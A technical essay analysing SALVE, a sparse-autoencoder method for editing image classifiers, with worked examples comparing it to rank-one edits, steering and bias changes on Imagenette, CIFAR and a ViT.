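These difficulties support the position that sparse autoencoders are better for discovering unknown concepts than for acting on known ones. If an autoencoder reveals that a classifier relies on photographers' watermarks, the finding is useful even if the dictionary lacks features for five other cues. Removing a known cue, however, requires a feature that covers all of that cue and little else. Someone who knows the cue can also compute a direction without a dictionary, using the average activations of images with and without the cue, as Kim and Do did for snow.

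Hoang and colleagues cite similar evidence from language models, where Wu and colleagues (2025) found sparse features unreliable for steering and often worse than simpler methods.

Some edits may work poorly because people chose the wrong features. Arad and colleagues (2025) distinguish features that mainly capture patterns in the input from features that have an understandable effect on the output, and argue that how well steering works depends on the type. Joseph and colleagues' steerability score can be used to select features in CLIP in a similar way. An editor could measure each candidate feature's effect first and discard features whose effect is too small or too large.

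Stevens and colleagues instead argue that discovering what a model uses requires intervening on its features. A set of images with blue feathers only suggests what a feature means to the model, and suppressing the feature tests that interpretation. On this view, researchers can't establish what the model uses from an autoencoder whose features they can't manipulate.

According to Hoang and colleagues, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) found that autoencoders with frozen random encoders and decoders did about as well as fully trained ones at causal editing and concept detection. If that holds for image models, a successful edit is weak evidence that the autoencoder learned anything from training, and experiments like those on the birds would need a random autoencoder as a control.

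The position seems too strong as a general rule for known cues in image classifiers. Joseph and colleagues knew their cues in advance, used labelled images to select groups of features, and got better results than with neurons or random features. But they did not compare these groups with a direction computed from the same labelled images, so their results can't show whether the autoencoder was worth training for this purpose.

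## A permanent sparse-feature edit of ResNet-18

Joseph and colleagues switched off CLIP's features while the model ran, whereas SALVE uses the same kind of feature to rewrite a classifier's last layer. Flovik tested SALVE mainly on a ResNet-18 fine-tuned on Imagenette, which has ten classes that are easy to tell apart: tench (a fish), English springer spaniels, cassette players, chain saws, churches, French horns, garbage trucks, petrol pumps, golf balls and parachutes. The current version of the dataset has 9,469 training images and 3,925 test images, or about 390 test images per class.

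### Finding a feature for each class

The first step is to train a linear sparse autoencoder on the network's 512-number penultimate activations. Flovik trained his for 1,000 passes through the data, with a sparsity weight λ of 0.001. He then averaged the codes zₙ of all images in each class k:

μₖ = (1/|Cₖ|) Σₙ zₙ, summed over the images n in Cₖ.

In the ResNet-18, a single feature stood out for each class, which Flovik calls the class's dominant feature. Because the encoder is linear, the average code of the church images equals the code of their average activation. The ranking therefore can't distinguish a feature that is moderately active on every church from one that is very active on a few.

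Neural collapse, in which the penultimate-layer activations of each class draw together as training continues, may explain why the classes separate so neatly. *Neural Collapse under Gradient Flow on Shallow ReLU Networks* (2025) shows that in small networks trained on well-separated data, all activations of a class end up pointing in the same direction, with the directions of different classes orthogonal to each other. *Extended Unconstrained Features Model for Exploring Deep Neural Collapse* (2022) finds the same orthogonal structure in a simplified model that treats the activations as free variables.

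These activations are never negative, so two activation vectors can be orthogonal only if no coordinate is active in both. Ideally, each coordinate would be active for at most one class, and scaling down the church coordinates would not affect the model's output for a photo of a golf ball. A ResNet-18 trained on photographs can only approximate this, because its classes share shapes and textures.

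Researchers commonly match features to classes after training the autoencoder. *ClasSAE* (2026) instead learns the match during training, so the class labels also shape the features. This could help an editor switch off a class, but it is less clear that it would help with concepts that several classes share, since those have no label of their own.

### Checking what a feature responds to

Flovik checks the features with heatmaps that show which parts of an image activate them. He calls the method Grad-FAM, after Grad-CAM, an older method that shows which parts of an image influence a class's logit. Let Fₖₚ be the value of channel k at position p in a feature map with P positions, and let φₗ be the value of feature l. Then

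βₖ = (1/P) Σₚ ∂φₗ/∂Fₖₚ

heatmapₚ = |Σₖ βₖ Fₖₚ|.

In a ResNet-18, the penultimate activation is the average of the last feature map over all positions. The encoder is linear, so φₗ is a constant plus one term for each position, and the heatmap on that feature map shows the exact size of each term. Because the heatmap takes absolute values, a region that lowers the feature looks the same as one that raises it. Flovik accepts this because his features can be negative, and a strong influence in either direction may be meaningful.

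For one picture of a golf ball, the dominant feature's heatmap covered the whole ball. A second feature responded to the ball's surface texture, and two weaker ones responded to parts of the golf club. Flovik also generated an image for the golf-ball feature by starting from noise and adjusting the pixels to increase the feature's value. Circular shapes appeared first, then the dimpled texture of golf balls.

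Both checks test the encoder, but the edit uses the decoder column. A convincing heatmap is therefore evidence that the feature is named correctly, but it doesn't establish what the edit will do.

### Scaling the columns of the last layer

To edit the network along feature l, Flovik changes each weight of the last layer to

w′ᵢⱼ = wᵢⱼ · max(0, 1 ± α|cⱼ|)

where cⱼ = D[j, l] is the feature's decoder entry for coordinate j, and α sets the strength of the edit. The plus sign strengthens the feature and the minus sign suppresses it. The maximum stops the factor at zero, so a weight can vanish but never change sign.

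The factor depends on the coordinate j but not on the class i. Each coordinate therefore gets the same factor, mⱼ, in all ten class rows, and the new logits are

z′ᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ mⱼ xⱼ + bᵢ.

The edit gives the same logits as multiplying each xⱼ by mⱼ before the original layer. An edit that suppresses the church feature therefore also scales the weights for golf balls and French horns. It leaves their logits unchanged only to the extent that those classes depend on other coordinates. The procedure uses the class "church" only to choose the decoder column.

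The edit changes only the last layer and leaves all earlier layers, the backbone, as they were. A photo of a church still produces the same 512 numbers, but the last layer uses them differently. That layer has 5,120 weights, but the edit has only 512 factors, and the decoder column and α determine all of them.

The formula also discards the sign of cⱼ. This is useful because flipping the signs of both a feature's code entries and its decoder column leaves the reconstruction unchanged. With the absolute value, both versions of the feature give the same edit.

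The edit can damage coordinates that the concept doesn't use. Suppose coordinate j is active on petrol pumps and near zero on churches. The church feature may then have a large negative entry at j, because the decoder has to lower that coordinate to rebuild a church's activation. Removing the feature from an activation would raise xⱼ. SALVE instead scales down the weights on xⱼ, which hardly affects churches but removes evidence for petrol pumps.

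The edit also acts on images in which the feature is inactive. A code entry can be zero because the contributions of several active coordinates cancel, but SALVE still scales the weights on those coordinates. By contrast, when Stevens and colleagues set a feature to zero in CLIP, they didn't directly change patches where it was already zero.

### A classifier with three coordinates

A small classifier without biases shows how this works. It has two classes and three coordinates:

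- The feature's decoder column is c = (0.8, 0.2, 0).
- The church weights are (2, 1, 0).
- The petrol-pump weights are (0.5, 2, 0).
- The image to classify has the activation x = (2, 1, 0.5).

The church logit is 2·2 + 1·1 = 5 and the petrol-pump logit is 0.5·2 + 2·1 = 3, so the classifier answers "church". Suppressing the feature multiplies the weights on the first coordinate by 1 − 0.8α and those on the second by 1 − 0.2α, as long as these factors are positive. The logits become

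church: 4(1 − 0.8α) + 1(1 − 0.2α) = 5 − 3.4α

petrol pump: 1(1 − 0.8α) + 2(1 − 0.2α) = 3 − 1.2α.

The "church" and "petrol pump" logits are equal at α = 2/2.2 ≈ 0.91, where both are about 1.91. With any stronger edit, the classifier predicts "petrol pump". Both logits fall as the edit gets stronger, but the church logit falls faster because most of it comes from the first coordinate.

A petrol pump photo with the activation (1, 2, 0.5) has logits of 4 for "church" and 4.5 for "petrol pump". Setting α = 1 lowers them to 2 and 3.3, but the correct answer's lead grows from 0.5 to 1.3. An edit can therefore scale down every class's weights without reducing accuracy on the other classes, and may even improve it.

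### The critical threshold

Flovik wants to measure how much a class depends on its dominant feature. For each image, he defines α_crit as the strength at which the logit of the correct class, without its bias, reaches zero. If no factor has reached zero, that logit is

z′ᵢ(α) = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ(1 − α|cⱼ|)xⱼ = zᵢ − αRᵢ, with Rᵢ = Σⱼ |cⱼ|wᵢⱼxⱼ.

Here zᵢ is the original logit without its bias, and Rᵢ is the rate at which the edit lowers it. Setting the expression to zero gives

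α_crit ≈ zᵢ / Rᵢ.

For the first image in the small example, this gives 5/3.4 ≈ 1.47. But the first coordinate's factor reaches zero at α = 1.25, and after that only the second coordinate contributes. The exact church logit is then 1 − 0.2α, which reaches zero only at α = 5. The table also shows the case where the church weight on the third coordinate is 0.5 instead of 0.

| α | Church, linear estimate | Church, exact | Petrol pump, exact | Church, exact, with a third weight of 0.5 |
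|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 3.00 | 5.25 |
| 0.91 | 1.91 | 1.91 | 1.91 | 2.16 |
| 1.25 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.50 | 1.00 |
| 1.47 | 0.00 | 0.71 | 1.41 | 0.96 |
| 3.75 | −7.75 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 5 | −12.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.25 |

The third coordinate has c = 0, so the edit never changes its weights, and the coordinate always adds 0.5 · 0.5 = 0.25 to the church logit. That logit therefore stays above zero at any α, although the linear formula gives a threshold of 5.25/3.4 ≈ 1.54. The prediction changes to "petrol pump" at α ≈ 1.02 and returns to "church" above 3.75, because by then the edit has also removed most of the evidence for petrol pumps. Flovik saw accuracy fall and then partly recover in a few networks from other training runs, and this effect may be one of the causes.

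Flovik also computes α_crit numerically from the exact formula. He keeps only images whose logit changes from positive to negative, so the statistics omit the images that most resist suppression. In the small example, this rule excludes even the original image, because its logit reaches zero and stays there.

Flovik describes the linear estimate as a lower bound on the exact value. That holds if all the weights involved are positive, but it can fail otherwise. Suppose that a coordinate with c = 0.4 contributes +4 to the logit and another with c = 1 contributes −1. Then z = 3 and R = 0.6, so the estimate is 5. The exact logit reaches zero earlier, at α = 2.5, because the negative contribution stays at zero after α = 1, whereas in the linear formula it turns positive. This probably matters little for Flovik's ResNet-18, because most of its factors were still positive at α_crit and the linear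 and numerical values were close.

#### What the threshold can compare

A classifier's answer depends on the differences between its logits, but α_crit depends on only one logit. In the small example, adding 1 to the third weight of both classes raises both logits by 0.5 at every α. This doesn't change the classifier's answers, before or after any edit along this feature, but the church logit no longer reaches zero. Two classifiers can therefore respond identically to the edit and have different values of α_crit.

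The strength at which the prediction flips doesn't have this problem. With the same linear approximation, class i loses its lead over class k at

α_flip ≈ (zᵢ + bᵢ − zₖ − bₖ) / (Rᵢ − Rₖ)

if Rᵢ is larger than Rₖ. The lowest value over all competing classes gives the first flip. For the original image this is (5 − 3)/(3.4 − 1.2) ≈ 0.91, which is exact because both factors are still positive at that strength.

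The thresholds also depend on the length of the decoder column. Doubling every cⱼ halves both α_crit and α_flip without changing the feature's direction. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) recommends constraining that length during training, but Flovik's published autoencoder has no such constraint. Its loss always favours longer columns, so their final length depends partly on when training stops.

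*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) recommends recording column lengths in any comparison. Without them, a lower α_crit for churches than for golf balls may only mean that the church column is longer. Multiplying each threshold by the length of its column would remove the effect of length. The thresholds for two photos of churches can be compared directly, because they share a column.

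Flovik suggests that a low α_crit could identify images whose classification is fragile, perhaps including those vulnerable to adversarial attacks, but leaves testing this to future work. The flip point seems better suited to this purpose, because an attack succeeds once the prediction changes, which may happen while the correct class's logit is still well above zero.

### Switching off churches

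Flovik's first demonstration uses a photo from outside Imagenette that contains both a church and a golf ball. The unedited network answered "church", and Grad-CAM showed that it relied mainly on the tower. Suppressing the dominant church feature changed the answer to "golf ball", and so did strengthening the golf-ball feature. After either edit, the Grad-CAM heatmap highlighted the ball instead of the tower.

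On the full test set, suppressing the church feature reduced accuracy on churches to near zero and left accuracy on the other classes largely unchanged. The edit therefore generalized to hundreds of churches not used in training. Accuracy on golf balls was nearly perfect before the golf-ball feature was strengthened and remained so afterward. That result can't show that strengthening a feature helps, because accuracy had almost no room to improve.

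As α increased, accuracy on churches stayed stable at first and then dropped sharply. Each photo has its own flip point, and the accuracy at a given α is the share of correctly classified photos that have not yet flipped. The sharp drop means most churches have similar flip points. Flovik found the same pattern for all ten classes, though the thresholds differed. Ten autoencoders trained from different random starting points gave nearly the same curves for churches.

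He also compared α_crit with α₅₀%, the strength at which accuracy on a class falls to 50%, and found that the two were close in the ResNet-18. In the small example, the exact α_crit is more than five times the flip point because the competing class's logit starts high and falls slowly. The close match in the ResNet-18 suggests that the strongest competitor's logit is usually near zero by the time the correct class's evidence runs out.

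Imagenette makes it hard to see side effects. Its ten classes are dissimilar, so it probably has few of the borderline images that Yang and colleagues used to test locality. It also has no monasteries or mosques, which an edit against churches would be most likely to affect.

Suppressing a whole class also has a trivial solution. Lowering the church bias by 1,000 would stop the network from ever predicting "church", and it changes one number and needs no autoencoder. A photo from another class would keep its predicted label unless the network had misclassified it as a church, so accuracy on the other classes could only stay the same or rise. Flovik's two baselines, the rank-one edit and steering, also reduced church accuracy to near zero with few side effects. SALVE's class-suppression results show that the dominant features matter to the classifier, but they are weak evidence that removing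 a class requires SALVE.

### A feature that two classes share

Sparse features could be more useful for concepts that have no class label, because no single bias controls them. Flovik found a feature he calls the tower feature. The test images that activated it most showed churches and petrol pumps with tower-like structures.

Suppressing this feature reduced accuracy on petrol pumps, left accuracy on churches largely unchanged and slightly increased accuracy on chain saws. Strengthening it increased accuracy on petrol pumps and reduced it on chain saws. Flovik concludes that the network relies heavily on the tower feature to recognise some older, column-shaped petrol pumps, but can recognise churches from other evidence, such as stained glass and steeples.

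This explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't establish it. Accuracy on churches would also change little if the network gave the tower coordinates little weight for that class, or if it classified most churches by such a large margin that losing some evidence didn't matter. Suppressing the tower feature together with the features for stained glass and steeples would be a better test. If churches have redundant evidence, the combined edit should reduce accuracy by much more than the sum of the drops from the separate edits.

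Flovik attributes the more surprising effect on chain saws to a spurious negative correlation, with the tower feature acting as evidence against "chain saw". In the formula, this means Rᵢ is negative for the chain-saw logit on photos of chain saws, so suppressing the feature raises that logit.

But accuracy on chain saws can rise while their logit falls, as the petrol-pump photo in the small example showed. If the network misclassifies some chain saws as petrol pumps, lowering the petrol-pump logit would correct some of those errors, and strengthening the feature would create more. The opposite effects of the two edits therefore fit both explanations. Computing Rᵢ for the chain-saw photos would show which is right, and requires only the weights, the activations and the decoder column.

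The effect is also small enough to warrant caution, since each class has about 390 test images and a change of one percentage point is only about four photos. The results of the two edits aren't independent, because both come from the same test images, and a few borderline photos could produce both.

Even so, the experiment shows that how strongly a class activates a feature is a poor guide to whether an edit will affect it. Churches and petrol pumps both activated the tower feature strongly, but only petrol pumps lost much accuracy. Accuracy on chain saws also changed, although they were not among the feature's typical images. An image need not contain anything like a tower to be affected, since the edit scales coordinates that other concepts may also use.

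An editor therefore has to measure the effect on every class, including those that seem unrelated to the concept. SALVE's formula suits edits meant to make the whole classifier rely less on towers. An editor who wants only the petrol-pump class to rely less on them could apply the same factors to the petrol-pump row alone, which would leave the other nine logits unchanged for every image.

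## Feature edit, rank-one edit and steering on the same task

Flovik also suppressed the church class in the ResNet-18 with a rank-one edit and with steering, and compared both with SALVE. All three methods cut accuracy on churches to near zero and left the other nine classes largely unaffected. He reports the results as confusion matrices, which count how often the network gives each answer for photos of each class. He concludes that SALVE is competitive with the other two methods.

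A tie can mean that the methods are equally good or that the task is too easy to tell them apart. The formulas for the last layer suggest the task is too easy. The derivations and worked examples that follow are not in Flovik's paper, but readers can check them using its formulas.

### A rank-one edit that cannot raise the church logit

Flovik says ROME inspired his rank-one baseline. The key k is the penultimate activation of one representative church photo. The new value v* is the network's own logits for that photo, with the church logit replaced by −10. He edits the last layer with the simplified rank-one formula, which replaces C with the identity. ROME itself edits a middle layer and uses C, so the baseline's result is weak evidence about ROME.

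Leaving biases aside, v* differs from Wk only in the church entry, so the edit changes only the church row. If z is the key photo's original church logit, the church logit of any photo with activation x falls by

(z + 10)(k·x) / ‖k‖².

A ResNet-18's penultimate activations are never negative, so k·x is never negative either. The edit therefore cannot raise the church logit on any image, and the other nine logits do not change. A photo that the network did not classify as a church before the edit keeps its label.

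In the small classifier from the SALVE example, the spillover matters little. The key k is the church photo's activation, (2, 1, 0.5), so ‖k‖² = 5.25. Moving the photo's church logit from 5 to −10 subtracts 15(k·x)/5.25 from the church logit of any image with activation x. For the petrol-pump photo, whose activation is (1, 2, 0.5), that is a drop of 12.1, or 81% of the full edit. The photo's predicted class doesn't change, because its church logit was already lower than its petrol-pump logit, which stays at 4.5. Most logit-based locality tests would still count the drop as serious damage.

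The large drop also explains why one photo is enough to remove the whole class. A church photo loses its label once its church logit drops by more than its lead over the runner-up. If the key's logit drops by 15, a photo with a lead of 5 needs just over a third of the key's overlap to lose its label.

Putting C back would remove the guarantee, because C⁻¹ can have negative entries even when no activation does. Suppose the other keys are (1, 0) and (1, 1), and the edit uses the key k = (1, 0). Then C⁻¹k = (1, −1), and a photo with the key (0, 1) gets the intended change with its sign reversed, so its church logit rises. A matrix C computed from all the training photos would also include the other churches, so the formula would penalize changes to their outputs. The simplified version is probably better for deleting a class.

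Flovik's pseudocode differs slightly from this description because it includes the biases in v* but not in Wk. The edit therefore adds bᵢ(k·x)/‖k‖² to the logit of every other class i, which counts those classes' biases twice on the key photo. This could change a few predictions where the top logits are close, but the effect is small if the biases are small.

### Steering before the last layer is a change of bias

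For steering, Flovik adds a fixed vector v to the penultimate activation h of every photo. The vector is a multiple of the dominant church feature's decoder column. Because his features can be negative, he gives the vector the opposite sign to the feature's average code on churches. Only the last linear layer comes after this point, so steering has the same effect as adding Wv to the ten stored biases. Saving those biases and deleting the hook would make the edit as permanent as SALVE's. *Why Steering Works* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same equivalence for language models, treating a steering vector as a change to a layer's bias, in contrast to weight changes, whose effect depends on the layer's input.

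Whatever the autoencoder learned about churches therefore reaches the steered classifier as ten numbers. In the small classifier, steering by −β(0.8, 0.2, 0) changes the church photo's logits to

church: 5 − 1.8β

petrol pump: 3 − 0.8β.

The church and petrol-pump logits are both 1.4 at β = 2, and above that the answer changes from church to petrol pump. The church logit falls by β relative to the petrol-pump logit on every photo, so with only two classes, lowering the church bias by β would give exactly the same answers.

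Flovik steered all ten classes at increasing strengths and got accuracy curves much like SALVE's. Neural collapse, in which a class's photos have nearly the same penultimate activation, may be part of the reason. If every church photo had exactly the same activation, SALVE would shift all their logits by the same amount, and its effect on churches would look just like a change of bias.

#### Where the equivalence stops

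Adding a fixed vector before an earlier linear layer is still equivalent to changing that layer's bias, so an editor can often store the edit there. But the nonlinear steps that follow make its effect on the logits vary from image to image, which last-layer biases cannot reproduce. Strong steering at an earlier layer can also produce activations unlike any the later layers received in training. Xu and colleagues suggest that this is why language models become less coherent under strong steering. A linear last layer doesn't have this problem because it applies the same linear map to every activation.

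Normalization also breaks the equivalence with the last layer's biases. Many vision transformers apply layer normalization just before the classifier, which subtracts the mean of a vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation. If an editor adds v before this step, its effect on the logits depends on the image. A small v has about half the effect on an image whose activation has twice the spread of another's. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) derives a simple additive effect for steering inside the attention layers of language models, but only by ignoring the normalization before them, which it calls a strong assumption. Steering after the last normalization avoids the problem.

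The vector must also be the same for every image. Stevens and colleagues set a feature's code entry to zero, which subtracts more where the feature is more active, so making that edit before the last layer would not be equivalent to changing the bias.

### Removing a class with one number

If steering is a change of bias, the natural baseline is to lower only the target class's bias, which changes a prediction only if the model originally predicted the target class. Steering can change other predictions too, because Wv also shifts the other classes' logits by different amounts.

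Research on machine unlearning, which tries to remove the influence of chosen training data from a trained network, has already examined the shortcut of lowering a class's bias. *Revisiting Machine Unlearning with Dimensional Alignment* (2024) points out that setting the bias to −∞ gives 0% accuracy on that class without any real unlearning. In *Classification-Head Bias in Class-Level Machine Unlearning* (2026), Zheng, Chen and colleagues subtracted between 10 and 25 from the bias of one class in ResNet-18 networks.

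| Dataset | Removed class, before and after (%) | Other classes, before and after (%) | Other classes, network retrained without the class (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| CIFAR-10 | 93.20 → 0.00 | 95.53 → 96.14 | 95.67 |
| CIFAR-100 | 76.00 → 0.00 | 76.49 → 76.56 | 77.18 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 52.00 → 0.00 | 65.18 → 65.26 | 66.36 |

The edit took about 0.02 seconds. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, it left the remaining classes with higher accuracy than any of the seven published unlearning methods compared. On CIFAR-10, the edited network correctly classified about 55 more of the 9,000 test images from the remaining classes than the original network did. The original network must have assigned those images to the removed class, and it classified them correctly once that label was unavailable.

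Zheng and colleagues also show that ordinary training pushes in the same direction. With the usual cross-entropy loss, the gradient for the bias of class k is

∂ℓ/∂bₖ = pₖ − 1 on an image of class k, and pₖ on any other image,

where pₖ is the probability that the network gives the class. A network retrained without churches only ever meets the second case, so each step of plain gradient descent lowers the church bias. When they removed three classes from CIFAR-10, both retraining and fine-tuning on the other seven left unusually low biases for the missing classes. The shortcut exaggerates something that retraining does anyway.

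Muizz, Rafiq and colleagues tested a similar mask in *UnAct* (2026), setting a class's weights to zero and its bias to −10,000. They scored each edit by how far its accuracy was from a retrained network's, adding the difference on the removed class to the difference on the other classes. The mask scored 0.09 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.33 on CIFAR-100, while the best of the three proper unlearning methods scored 0.08 and 0.38. They conclude that a low score shows only that a network no longer predicts the class.

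UnAct, an edit similar to SALVE's, selects the channels that respond most to the class being removed, then weakens both the filters that compute them and their columns in the last layer. Weakening only the columns reduced accuracy on that class from 93.3% to 0.6% on CIFAR-10, but only from 81.0% to 41.4% on CIFAR-100. SALVE also scales whole columns, but it takes the scaling factors from a decoder column.

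Despite the poor CIFAR-100 result, scaling columns more strongly might have removed a class there. Muizz and colleagues had chosen the settings for the full edit, and on CIFAR-100 these settings only multiply about a tenth of the columns by 0.3, once. But even a successful edit would have had no advantage on this task, because the mask reached 0% without any images of the class.

Changing one number is enough to remove the class without losing a correct answer on any other class, so class removal is useful for detecting methods that fail but not for ranking those that succeed.

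### Where the removed photos go

The edits differ in how they affect the other classes. We can see this by adding a third class, "golf ball", with weights (0, 0, 4), to the small classifier. The church photo then has logits of 5 for "church", 3 for "petrol pump" and 2 for "golf ball". A second photo, of a petrol pump, has the activation (0.2, 1.2, 0.6), and its two highest logits, for "petrol pump" and "golf ball", are close. The table gives the logits in the order church, petrol pump, golf ball.

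| Edit | Church photo | Answer | Petrol-pump photo | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0, 3.0, 2.0 | Church | 1.6, 2.5, 2.4 | Petrol pump |
| SALVE, α = 1 | 1.6, 1.8, 2.0 | Golf ball | 1.0, 1.9, 2.4 | Golf ball |
| Steering, β = 2 | 1.4, 1.4, 2.0 | Golf ball | −2.0, 0.9, 2.4 | Golf ball |
| Rank-one edit to −10 | −10.0, 3.0, 2.0 | Petrol pump | −3.8, 2.5, 2.4 | Petrol pump |
| Church bias lowered by 15 | −10.0, 3.0, 2.0 | Petrol pump | −13.4, 2.5, 2.4 | Petrol pump |

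All four edits stop the network from predicting "church". With the rank-one edit or the bias change, the network labels the church photo "petrol pump", its original second choice, and still labels the petrol-pump photo correctly. SALVE and steering also lower the petrol-pump logit, because it uses some of the same coordinates as the church logit. The golf-ball logit uses none of these coordinates, so it becomes the highest on both photos, and the petrol-pump photo loses its correct label. Such close cases are probably rare on Imagenette, which would explain why Flovik saw few side effects from any method.

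Muizz and colleagues counted how often an edited network and one retrained without the removed class predicted the same class for the removed images. On CIFAR-10, the predictions matched on 62.4% of the removed class's test images with the mask but only 31.4% with UnAct, although both methods reduced accuracy on the class to zero. A comparison of SALVE with its baselines could use the same measure. The retrained network is the right reference if the aim is to imitate a classifier that never saw churches, but an edit meant to send church photos to a particular class needs a different reference.

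### The advantages that SALVE claims

Flovik accepts that the outcomes are similar and argues for SALVE on other grounds, including permanence. But the rank-one edit is also permanent, and steering at this layer becomes permanent when someone saves the new biases. The bias change is easier to audit, because only ten numbers differ from the original, and easier to reverse, because subtracting Wv undoes it. SALVE multiplies weights by factors that can reach zero, and nobody can recover a zeroed weight without a copy of the original model.

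Graded control doesn't set SALVE apart either. Steering has an adjustable strength β, and a bias can take any value. Brown and colleagues applied part of a rank-one edit by mixing the old and new weights. In the two-class example, 2/15 of the full rank-one edit brings the church photo to a tie between the classes.

SALVE has an advantage over the rank-one edit for concepts that are not classes. The rank-one edit requires an example and a list of target logits, and it isn't obvious what those logits should be for "rely less on towers". With a sparse feature, the editor only has to choose a column and a strength. Steering has the same advantage because it uses the same columns, but steering along several features at once still amounts to a single change to the ten biases.

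The strongest claim is that SALVE's effect depends on the photo. Flovik argues that adding a fixed vector cannot reveal how much a particular input relies on a concept. In the two-class version of the small classifier, a second church photo has the activation (4, 4, 0). Its logits are 12 and 10, so it has the same lead of 2 as the first photo. Steering flips both photos at β = 2. SALVE flips the first at α ≈ 0.91 and the second at α = 0.5, where both of its logits are 8.4. The second photo flips at a smaller α because its small lead is the difference between two large logits, and the edit lowers the church logit more than the other.

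The strength at which steering flips a photo from "church" to "petrol pump" therefore depends only on the initial gap between the two classes' logits, which can be measured without an autoencoder. SALVE's flip point also depends on which coordinates produced that gap. This supports Flovik's argument against fixed steering, but not against every alternative, because the rank-one edit also depends on the photo, through k·x, and so does steering that sets a feature to zero.

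An engineer could use SALVE's formula for diagnosis, to find fragile church photos without changing the weights. Computing α_crit, or the flip point, takes only the photo's activation, the last layer's weights and a decoder column. If the engineer then wanted to remove the church class, lowering its bias would still be the safer edit.

### Tasks that would separate the methods

Changing the biases cannot give different answers to two photos with the same ten logits, even if only one shows a tower. Steering with a fixed vector before the last layer has the same limit. SALVE can separate the two photos if their activations differ at the coordinates it scales. A useful task therefore requires the edit to change the answers for some photos of a class but not for others with similar logits.

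Waterbirds, a dataset of birds on land and water backgrounds, would make a good test. A classifier that relies on the background tends to mistake water birds on land for land birds, and land birds on water for water birds. Raising the "water bird" bias can correct the first mistake but can only add to the second, and lowering it has the opposite effect. With two classes, no bias change can raise accuracy on both groups, but an edit that weakens the influence of the background could. If SALVE improved both, it would do something that steering with a fixed vector before the last layer cannot.

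Strengthening a class would be harder than removing it. Zheng and colleagues found that raising a class's bias too far makes the network assign many images of other classes to it. The simplified rank-one edit has a similar problem, since it raises the class's logit for every photo that overlaps with the key. SALVE might do better by adding most to photos that already contain the relevant evidence. Flovik's golf-ball experiment could not test this because accuracy on golf balls was nearly perfect from the start. A class that the network recognises only half the time would leave room for the methods to differ.

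The tower feature is the most promising candidate available, but Flovik tested it only with SALVE. Lowering and raising the petrol-pump bias could produce the same pattern of class accuracies if the network sometimes confuses chain saws with petrol pumps.

To show the difference, someone could label which petrol-pump test photos show an old, column-shaped pump, then adjust SALVE, steering, the rank-one edit and a plain bias change until each causes the same number of new errors on the petrol-pump photos. If SALVE acts on towers, its new errors should be mainly on column-shaped pumps, and more so than those from the bias change, which causes errors on the photos where petrol pump had the smallest lead over the next class.

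## The feature edit on a vision transformer, on 100 classes and on other training runs

Flovik repeated the church edit on a ViT-B/16 fine-tuned on Imagenette. The autoencoder took the 768 numbers of the final [CLS] token as input, and its sparsity weight λ was 0.01, ten times the value for the ResNet-18. Suppressing the dominant church feature again cut accuracy on churches to near zero and left the other nine classes largely unaffected. He reports similar success with the other classes.

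The ten classes lose their accuracy at more widely spread values of α than on the ResNet-18. The linear estimate of α_crit, the strength at which the correct class's logit reaches zero, is far below the exact value. Predictions flip well before α reaches α_crit, so α₅₀% is much lower.

### Why the linear estimate fails

The linear formula is exact until the first factor 1 − α|cⱼ| reaches zero. Flovik computed these factors at each image's α_crit. On the ResNet-18, most were still positive, but on the ViT, a large share would have been negative, and he concludes that the approximation is invalid for most samples.

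Let tⱼ = wᵢⱼxⱼ be coordinate j's contribution to the church logit. The formula implies that the linear estimate can be exact for an image only if some contributions are negative. If all are positive, the logit reaches zero only when every contributing factor does, and the estimate is far too low. For example, suppose a church photo has contributions of 4, 1 and −2, with decoder entries of 0.8, 0.2 and 0. The logit is 3, and it falls to zero at α = 3/3.4 ≈ 0.88. Both affected factors are still positive there, so the estimate is exact. Without the −2, the estimate is 5/3.4 ≈ 1.47, but the exact value is 5.

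The ResNet-18's good agreement therefore suggests that its photos contain evidence against their own class, and that the edit weakens the evidence for the class until the evidence against it is stronger. In the ViT, the edit has to switch off many coordinates entirely before the logit reaches zero. The length of the decoder column can't explain this difference, because doubling it halves α_crit and leaves every product α_crit|cⱼ| the same.

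Flovik suggests the cause is the "curved" way ViTs represent images. His source, *Curved Representation Space of Vision Transformers* (2022), moved an input along a straight line and tracked the penultimate activation. In transformers, unlike in convolutional networks, the activation's direction of movement changed significantly from step to step. But SALVE keeps the image and its activation x fixed while α grows, and the logit is the same piecewise linear function of α however the network computed x. Curvature could matter only indirectly, through the activations it gives each class.

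Layer normalization may also contribute. A ViT-B/16 normalizes the [CLS] vector between its last block and its classifier, and a learned gain rescales each coordinate. Flovik takes the activation "after the final transformer encoder block", which could mean before or after this step. If the activation is taken before normalization, a coordinate with a large decoder entry could still have little effect on the logits.

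### Why predictions flip early

Flovik's second hypothesis for the gap between α₅₀% and α_crit is that ViTs produce less confident logits, so a smaller change is enough to make a competing class the top prediction. He cites *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021), which found that ViTs are among the best-calibrated image models. A well-calibrated model's probabilities match how often it is right, so it should be very confident on an easy task like Imagenette. *Curved Representation Space of Vision Transformers* supports his hypothesis better, since it reports that transformers are underconfident and that the decision boundary lies near the original data.

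Besides low confidence, the cause could be an amount that all ten logits share, which affects α_crit but not the answer. Subtracting the average of the ten weight rows from each row would remove this amount. The subtraction would not change any answer, before or after the edit, because the edit multiplies a coordinate by the same factor in every row.

In the two-class example from earlier, the church weights (2, 1, 0) become (0.75, −0.5, 0), and the church logit for the original photo becomes

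1.5(1 − 0.8α) − 0.5(1 − 0.2α) = 1 − 1.1α.

The centred logit reaches zero at α ≈ 0.91, exactly where the prediction flips, instead of at α = 5. With ten classes and no biases, it reaches zero when the class's logit has fallen to the average of all ten, and by then another class must have caught up. If centring closed most of the ViT's gap, the cause would be an offset shared by all the logits, not low confidence.

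### Classes that resist

Flovik writes that all classes of the ViT "could be suppressed to near-zero accuracy", but a page later he discusses accuracy curves that level off above zero even at high α. These statements are consistent only if "near-zero" includes a small remaining accuracy. He gives the curves but not the final accuracies.

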